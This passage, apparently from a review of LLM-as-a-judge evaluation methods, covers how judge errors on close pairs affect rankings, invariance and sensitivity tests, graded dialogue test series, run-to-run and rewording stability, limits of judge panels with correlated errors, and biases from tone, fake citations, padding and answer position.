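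### When errors on close pairs matter

A researcher who only wants a ranking of many items can tolerate a judge that is poor at close cases. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies RankJudge's ratings. The model gives each text a strength, and the chance that text A beats text B depends on the difference d between their strengths:

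P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the difference in quality, d, is 0.2, the better text should win 55% of comparisons, so even an ideal judge would often choose the worse one. These choices tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If d is 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a judge that keeps choosing the worse text moves it far up the ranking.

Brocai and Becker ran a simulation in which every judge agreed with people on 60% of pairs, and varied only which pairs the judges got wrong. The rankings became much worse as the disagreements shifted from pairs close in quality to pairs far apart in quality.

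They then had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice after a swap in 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so in 78%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma kept its choice in 46% of the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart but only 9% of the closest quarter, and the distant pairs were enough to put the texts roughly in order. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

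This is an argument for testing judges on large differences if the study ranks many systems of widely varying quality. It doesn't help a study that compares two versions of one chatbot, where the only difference in quality is small. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as researchers compare systems of similar quality.

Averaging over many prompts can reveal a small difference that single comparisons miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared a language model with compressed versions of itself. A judge scored their answers from 1 to 7. Heavy compression lowered scores by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 points on multi-step maths, while milder compression changed them by no more than 0.3 points. Even when the unmodified model answered the same prompt twice, the difference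 between the two scores had a standard deviation of 0.94, so a single comparison can easily favour the worse version. Averages over about 40 prompts per subject were accurate to within 0.3 points. However, averaging does not remove a consistent bias towards one version.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues tested the smallest differences of all, often a change of one or two words. Their two tests of a valid judge give two numbers:

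- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict.

A judge that always returns the same verdict keeps it after every harmless edit (S = 1) and every meaningful edit (R = 0). A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. For both judges, S and R average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

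No edit belongs to both groups, so a judge can have any combination of S and R. Even extensive evidence that a judge ignores formatting would therefore not show how sensitive it is.

The judges read scientific claims rather than dialogue and had to decide whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened what a claim covered, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or order of clauses.

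One language model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and three people independently labelled all 478 edits. People decided which edits were meaningful so that the experiment would not just compare models with models. The annotators did not know which sentence was the original, and answered only whether the second one claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit counted if most annotators agreed with its intended effect. The researchers also dropped any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

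Of 288 edits meant to change a claim's reach or certainty, 42 failed the human check. Of 190 edits meant to be harmless, 94 failed, including every edit that added padding or detail. Padding phrases such as "as is well known" add a new claim. One annotator also thought that describing a thing more precisely changes the claim, but the other two did not. The final value of S therefore covers formatting, formality and clause order, but not length.

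Seven judges from outside both model families scored the claims on a graded scale, and the researchers chose each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. Otherwise, a judge could look more sensitive just by changing its verdict more readily. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) and 32% of meaningful ones (R = 0.319), so they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits.

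| | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Average of seven judges | 0.945 | 0.319 |
| Least sensitive judge (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.979 | 0.093 |

All seven judges detected more often that a claim had been broadened (38% on average) than that it had been made more certain (26%). Replacing "some" with "all" changed the verdict in 45% of cases, and removing a hedge changed it in 21%.

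The high S is partly a result of the chosen cut-offs, so the accompanying low R is the informative figure. R may be slightly too low, because a judge can notice a change but consider it too small to move the claim into another category. None of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026. It is not known whether judges of dialogue would miss as much, but a chatbot's contradiction of something a user said ten turns ago can also depend on one or two words.

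### A graded series for dialogue

A researcher can find the smallest difference in quality that a judge can detect by testing it on progressively smaller differences, much as Usami and colleagues did with answers that met up to five requirements. For dialogue, the series can start with a response picked at random from another dialogue and end with one that contradicts a single detail.

In one example, the system plays Ines, the blunt retired ferry captain. A storm has torn off half her neighbour's roof, and he asks her where to start. He mentioned earlier that he has a bad knee and that his fit brother is staying with him. The system replies: "Tarp over the hole before it rains again. Your brother climbs. Not you, with that knee."

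| Version | Reply | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Get a tarp on that hole before more rain. Send your brother up. Your knee won't take it." | Whether the judge gives equally good replies the same score |
| Cross-dialogue random | "Two tickets for the late showing, please." | Whether the judge uses the conversation at all |
| On topic, no answer | "Worst storm on this coast in ten years. Half the harbour lights are out." | Whether relevance requires more than a shared topic |
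| Off-persona | "Oh, you poor thing!! Pop a tarp on before it rains again, and let your brother climb, not you, with that poor knee!" | Whether the persona score responds to the voice |
| One contradicted detail | "Tarp over the hole before it rains again. You climb. Not your brother, with that knee." | Whether the judge compares the reply with earlier turns |

Each version should lower some scores and leave others unchanged. The off-persona reply gives the same advice, so its persona score should drop while its relevance score stays high. The reply that contradicts a detail from the conversation keeps Ines's voice, so only its score for consistency with the conversation should fall. If the rubric has no consistency criterion, the judge has no clear reason to mark that reply down, and failing to do so would be the rubric's fault.

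The series is ordered by how hard each problem is to spot, not by how serious it is. For example, telling a man with a bad knee to go onto a wet roof is a more serious problem than being too sweet to him.

Even for the random step, the series should use conversations with enough detail to rule out most random replies. In a pilot on astronomy questions, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a judge decide whether a set of evidence addressed a research question, then swapped in the evidence for a different question. Positive verdicts dropped from 12 of 16 to 1 of 16 for one group of specific questions, but only from 11 to 5 for questions from a generic template.

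Software can produce many of the worse versions. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages good answers to a chosen severity and treats the originals as better by construction. In dialogue, severity could be the number of contradicted details. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. People should still read the results without knowing which version is which, because some edits in Chen and colleagues' study failed human checking. They should also compare the reworded replies with the originals, since an accidental improvement would look like a bias in the judge.

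The judge should score each version in a separate call. If one call included both the original and the contradicted version, the swapped "you" and "your brother" would stand out, a shortcut that RankJudge avoids by writing its conversations separately. Scoring the original and five other versions of 200 conversations takes 1,200 calls.

The results should be reported in separate rows, one for each step, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. For example, a judge might have an AUC within conversations of 0.97 for random replies, 0.88 for replies that stay on topic without answering, 0.81 for off-persona replies and 0.56 for contradicted details. Its average would be about 0.8, but it would be nearly useless for studying chatbots' memory, though suitable for studying how well they stay in character.

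A low figure at the last step can also mean that the test is too small. Kaplan checks that the test can detect a real loss by including versions whose losses had been measured in earlier experiments. The judge ranked those versions correctly, although the losses were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. A dialogue team can run a similar check using mistakes from its own system's logs. For example, if people have confirmed 50 replies in which the chatbot forgot what a user had told it, the team can pair each reply with a corrected version and test the judge on the kind of error it will need to detect.

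## How stable the scores are when scoring is repeated

Most of the experiments so far used one score or verdict per reply. If a second run would have given a different result, part of the apparent difference between two replies is noise. Researchers test this by judging the same replies again with the same prompt, a reworded prompt or a different judge.

### The same prompt again

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 general prompts ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted how often a single score matched the most frequent of the ten. Scores from the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched 70–80% of the time. Scores from Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B matched only 40–50% of the time, although Prometheus was trained specifically to judge.

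Pairwise verdicts on conversations also vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) ran three judges three times each on two-turn conversations from MT-Bench. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two ratings. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

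The instability is concentrated in a minority of tasks. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. But the median task had a rate of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while each judge had eight tasks above 20%. The program also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of these flips may come from order rather than chance.

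Setting the temperature to 0 makes a commercial judge more repeatable, but not fully. In Yagubyan's test it reduced the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on stored answers. For each judge, the table gives the chance that two runs disagree about the same comparison, on two public sets of user prompts, and the mean score it gave on MT-Bench.

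| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean MT-Bench score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 7.64 |

One possible cause is that cloud services process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the hardware rounds intermediate results. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the judge model picks and alter the reasoning that follows. Ayyagari measured the effect but did not test its cause.

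These two studies calculate flip rates differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. If ten runs split 7–3, Yagubyan's measure gives 30%, the share of runs in the minority. Ayyagari's gives 47%, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree.

Unstable verdicts matter much less for averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, yet its top one, top three and top five contained the same systems in all ten runs. But Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the possible pairs of runs, because several systems had nearly equal scores.

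### Why good replies tie and random ones don't

Repeated scoring also shows that many judges use only a small part of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, Girrbach's judges nearly always gave the better response in a pair a high score, often above 8. But Qwen2.5 70B and Selene also gave the worse responses an average score between 7 and 8.

As a result, many responses receive tied scores. Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences between the same responses. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as correct. It therefore tied 42.5% of the pairs and reversed GPT-4's preference in only 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B scored the preferred response higher in 16.9% of pairs, or 85.9% counting ties, so it tied 69% of them.

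A ten-point scale reduced Llama 70B's ties to 27.1% of pairs but raised reversals to 11.7%. With each tie counted as half a success, as in the AUC, its success rate rose from 71% to 75%. The extra points therefore carried some information, though less than the drop in ties suggests.

The two replies used earlier to explain probability-weighted scores show how bunching and sampling combine. The weaker reply gets a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the better reply gets those scores with probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35. If the judge samples one score for each, the better reply wins 43.5% of the time, ties 46.5% of the time and loses 10% of the time. A random response from another dialogue that gets a 1 with a probability of 0.9 and a 2 otherwise loses to both replies every time. A judge can therefore pass a random-selection control perfectly on every run and still need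 many more scores to separate two competent systems.

Pairwise comparison avoids some ties, but verdicts are still unstable when the two answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on two sets of answers to 650 questions. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much like the candidates in a same-context random arm. The researchers counted a verdict as inconsistent if it did not reverse when the two answers swapped places. Inconsistency was about three times as common in the hard set, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases.

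Scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that score one response lower but choose it in a direct comparison, and judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o-mini) or 0.36 points (GPT-4.1-mini) out of 10. Such small gaps may mean that the scores are too coarse, as they were for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, so Yagubyan is too quick to treat these verdicts as false certainty.

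### Repeatable judges that are still wrong

A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable because it makes the same mistake every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three collections of answer pairs at temperature 0, gathering about 541,000 judgments. They tested 16 of the judges both by repeating comparisons and by showing the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. Yet their position bias, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer, was 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

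Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on raw agreement with human labels. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 0.34 to 0.41 higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second better, tie). If these are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, well above its actual kappa of 0.511. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.67, close to the two thirds that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. About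 half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap would then come from ties and half from chance. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better answer, the average gap was only 10 points.

A judge's rank also depends on the test material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they might do better in normal use.

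### How many repeats are enough

Yagubyan estimated how often a majority vote over fewer repeats matches the majority verdict over 50 repeats. A single verdict from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini matched it 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% took 3 repeats, and reaching 95% took 11.

These averages combine two kinds of task. Where fewer than 10% of verdicts went against the majority, one repeat was enough to reach 90% and three were enough to reach 95%. On the other tasks, reaching 90% took 15 repeats, and 50 repeats were not enough to reach 95%. This is because repeats help less when a judge is almost evenly split. An answer that a judge picks 80% of the time wins a majority of 11 verdicts 99% of the time, but an answer it picks 55% of the time wins only 63% of the time. It makes more sense to report the second case as a near-tie than to keep voting until one side wins.

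A stable majority can also be wrong, since it is compared only with the judge's own verdict over 50 repeats. Haldar and Hockenmaier checked accuracy directly, on whether news summaries were factually consistent with their articles. A majority of three sampled runs was right somewhat more often than a single run without sampling.

| Judge | One sampled run (average) | Majority of three | No sampling |
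|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off makes the judge repeatable, but it doesn't remove the error in its scores. It only fixes which error the researcher gets.

Pointwise scores also vary when a judge rescores the same answer. In Yagubyan's data, their standard deviation was about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, pooled over both judges. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.85 points. To distinguish two answers whose true averages differ by 0.36 points, the judge would have to score each about 21 times.

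A study that compares systems rather than single replies usually gains more from scoring new dialogues than from rescoring the same ones. Suppose the paired score differences between two systems have a variance of 0.64, of which 0.24 is run-to-run noise. Scoring every reply twice halves the noise and reduces the variance to 0.52. Doubling the number of dialogues takes the same number of judging calls but is equivalent to reducing the variance to 0.32.

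Ayyagari's results support this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked systems on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems were too close to separate statistically. A perfectly repeatable judge would also have left six pairs unresolved, because 500 prompts were too few. Repeated scoring is more useful when each verdict matters individually, such as when it decides which reply a chatbot sends.

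### A reworded prompt

A judge that gives the same answer each time it sees a prompt may still change its answer when the question is reworded. *JudgeSense* separates the effect of rewording from the variation between repeats. Its 25 judges answered each of 880 items twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is factually correct and the other asks whether it is accurate. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats of one prompt minus the agreement between the two wordings.

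Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges scored a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they judged factual accuracy, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. These averages leave out judges whose repeats agreed less than 90% of the time on a task, since their agreement could not fall much further. Seven of the judges came from one company and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the study's threshold for an important loss.

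Llama 3 8B is the extreme case. It gave the same coherence score every time the prompt was identical but only 67% of the time when the wording changed, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the inconsistency.

When the researchers reduced the coherence scores to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so more than half of the loss came from the width of the scale. Most disagreements were by a single point on the scale. A one-point shift is small compared with the gap for a cross-dialogue random arm, but it is ten times the 0.10 gap in the invented same-context example. If the new wording shifts every reply's score equally, subtracting one arm from the other cancels the shift. The safest check is to run the whole comparison with two or three wordings and see whether the gap remains.

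Yagubyan also tried a second wording on ten tasks, with 20 repeats each. The majority verdict changed on three tasks for GPT-4.1-mini and two for GPT-4o-mini. Some of those changes could be due to chance, since the majority of 20 repeats can flip on a close task.

The software that calls the judge can affect stability even more than the wording does. When *JudgeSense* called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, repeated coherence scores agreed 99.8% of the time, but they agreed only 68.4% of the time when an agent program sent the model the same items in batches of fifty.

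### A different judge

Replacing the judge can change the scores of the same replies. In Ayyagari's study, the same MT-Bench answers averaged 9.58 when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them and 7.64 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A researcher who switched judges between two versions of a chatbot could easily mistake the difference in scores for a change in quality.

Rankings are more stable, but they can still change. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 13 of 45 pairs of systems differently, though a length limit had cut off some of the answers, which may have increased the disagreement. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Repeating the scoring with Gemini alone would therefore have made four results look more reliable than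 they were.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four collections of human-labelled judgments. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. The gain from this step was statistically reliable on LLMBar and on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. No other increase in Qwen3 size produced a reliable gain, and no MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it. The best judge was GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

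When a team changes its judge, it should rescore the stored replies of every system and every random arm, because the old judge's scores can't serve as a baseline for the new judge's.

### Why a panel of judges gains little

If single judges are unreliable, one remedy is to take the majority verdict of several, which works well when they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

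Judges tend to fail on the same pairs, however. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each pair its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Across pairs, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its two parameters depend on the average accuracy p and the correlation ρ between errors:

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 1, q is near 0 or 1 for almost every pair, so the judges are nearly always all correct or all wrong. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the 1,000 pairs divide as follows.

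| Judges who are right | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 512 | 725 |
| Two | 384 | 80 |
| One | 96 | 64 |
| None | 8 | 131 |
| Majority right | 896 | 805 |

Voting can correct an error only when exactly one judge is wrong. With correlated errors, that happens on 80 pairs, compared with 384 if the errors were independent. On another 64 pairs, the two wrong judges outvote the correct one. The panel's accuracy is 80.5%, hardly better than one judge's.

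A correlation of 0.7 is realistic when a panel consists of one model sampled several times. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Their formula predicted the accuracy of such panels to within 2 percentage points, while the formula for independent votes was typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM.

Different models make less similar mistakes, but the overlap is still large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts it into a number of independent votes:

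effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more such judges could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

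The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. The panel can still be useful to a researcher without labels, who can't know which judge is best. On the first set, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random would be on average.

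A panel can beat its best single judge even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their combined verdict beat each of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%, although a panel can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

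Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. For significance tests, it proposes counting each pair of responses as one observation, however many judges voted on it.

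In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan try to predict which of a panel's verdicts are wrong without using human labels. Their risk score rises when the panel is nearly evenly split, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, and when verdicts change with answer order or rubric. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote on 34% of items. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it disagreed on 19.5%, compared with 22% to 25% when simpler measures of uncertainty were used to choose the half. Some of those disagreements may reflect differences in people's tastes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with definite answers, the error rate was 23% overall but 6% in the low-risk half, so people could focus their checking on the other half.

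## How irrelevant features change the scores

A judge's verdict can change by chance from one run to the next, or systematically because a reply is longer, comes second or contains a fake citation. Features like these are cues if they aren't part of what the rubric scores. Tone would be a cue under a rubric for factual accuracy, but not under ChatNPC's rubric, which gives higher scores to replies that suit the player's emotion.

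### Counting the verdicts that a cue changes

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers take two responses, one of them known to be better, and record the judge's verdict. They then add the cue to one response, keep the quality the same and ask again. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also send every original prompt a second time. This gives two rates:

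- The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the original prompt again.
- The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same when the judge sees the prompt with the cue.

The excess is the difference between them:

E = CR − RR

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts on a plain repeat, so CR is 0.90, and the cue alone would change 20. About 2 of those 20 would change back by chance, and about 8 of the other 80 would change by chance. That leaves 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts, so RR is 0.74 and the excess, E = CR − RR, is 0.16, slightly below the cue's true effect of 0.20. With only two possible verdicts, the excess can understate the effect but never overstate it, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the cue.

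Subtracting the verdicts a judge changes even when the prompt stays the same matters for inconsistent judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 11% of its verdicts when a note gave one of the assistants an identity, such as "refugee", but it changed about 9% when the prompt stayed the same, so the excess was 2 verdicts per 100. A note that called the assistant a software engineer produced the same excess.

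For pointwise scoring, a study can measure the mean change in score instead of counting changed verdicts. Random rises and falls cancel out in the mean, so it needs no correction for chance.

### Judges from 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues took most of their tests from CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases, and ran them on seven language-model judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent the judges of 2024. The five from 2026 are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. (The study also covers eight decision models that return probabilities instead of text, and both order and tone swayed all eight.)

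The tests of tone and padding use maths and science questions with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. The remaining tests use questions from public preference data, where one response is labelled as better. Every judge had instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. The table gives the excess as changed verdicts per 100.

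| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Emotional tone on either response | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Fake citation on the worse response | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on the better response | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse response | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

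Position bias was the best-known weakness of early judges, but it has almost disappeared in this test. Tone and citations still change many verdicts, and padding the better response changes more verdicts than it did in 2024.

Researchers can tell whether a judge rewards or punishes a cue by adding it to each response in turn and comparing the judge's accuracy in the two cases. The excess doesn't show this. Here is the share of correct verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the median judge from 2026.

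| Cue | Judge | No cue | On the worse response | On the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | 2026 median | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Fake citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Fake citation | 2026 median | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 median | 97% | 99% | 30% |

Padding and citations lead GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate a response higher and the newer judges to rate it lower. Adding a citation to the worse response raises the newer judges' accuracy to 89%, but only because they favor the response without the citation, even when it is the worse one. Someone who padded only the worse responses would wrongly conclude that length does not affect these judges.

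Some of this drop in scores may be justified, because GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations. One refers to a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela explains why young birds leave the nest. Nobody has tested whether the same judges also lower scores for real citations.

The tone results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and one angry answer begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The two answers in each pair originally differed in clarity and coherence, and a rewrite like this probably reduces both qualities. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which also suggests they altered more than the tone. Still, even a cheerful tone on the better answer changed 44% of the median judge's verdicts, which matters because many chatbots are cheerful by default.

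### Why studies disagree about length

Other studies still find judges that favour long responses. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of responses that people had already compared. To test cues of style and length, they used a language model to remove the cue from the better response and add it to the worse one. When the cue was length, 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's previously correct verdicts became wrong, as did 31% of o4-mini's, 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 74% of those from Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge.

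In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long and subtracted the share of verdicts favoring the shorter answer from the share favoring the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges. Where their judges overlap, the studies mostly agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo favors longer responses in both studies that include it, and the Claude models show little or no preference for longer responses in any of the three studies.

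The studies also differ in what the extra text contains. Lukassen and colleagues used padding that repeats the answer and adds no information, which a careful reader might dislike. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared real summaries of news articles, where a longer one can cover more of the article. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. This fell to 57% when a program made the models rewrite their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work, which also argues that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. If so, judges that prefer longer responses are partly preferring their content. Soumik's judges, including those that didn't otherwise favour length, chose a complete answer over a cut-off one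 in at least 88% of cases.

It also matters which response carries the cue. JudgeBiasBench lengthens only the worse response, so it detects judges that reward length but not those that punish it. The same design explains why an emotional tone misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 5.5% of cases. The tone was always on the worse response, where it hardly misled the 2026 judges either. JudgeBiasBench also doesn't subtract the verdicts that would have changed if the judge had simply been run again on the same input, so its figures are somewhat too high for inconsistent judges.

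### Position still matters for close pairs

Zarei and colleagues equalised the length of the summaries, then showed every pair in both orders to four judges, which had to name a winner. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 53% of pairs. The lowest rate for any judge was 24%. These rates include some chance changes, but they are far above the excess of 6 or less in the table of 2026 judges.

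The summaries were very similar, and the judges were older or smaller than the 2026 group. When two texts are hard to tell apart, a judge that has to choose may do so by position. Soumik found almost no position effect in five judges, but the test used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties. The dark-current experiments showed that a judge can pass that test and still choose by position when two equally good answers use different words.

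The position that the judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1's errors nearly always favoured the first summary when the article came first, and mostly favoured the second when the article came last. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A prompt for judging dialogue has a similar layout, with the conversation in place of the article, so the reply next to the conversation may have an advantage.

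Showing each pair in both orders reveals the problem, but it doesn't produce a verdict when the two answers conflict. Allowing ties alone made the judges' answers disagree more often between the two orders in six of the eight combinations. Disagreement fell when the judges could declare ties and also had to analyse each summary in writing before comparing them, one criterion at a time. It was 44% to 65% lower than when they judged by criterion without either measure. But the judges then consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Most of the others became stable ties, which are little help to a researcher who needs to know which of two similar systems is better.

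### Formatting and authorship

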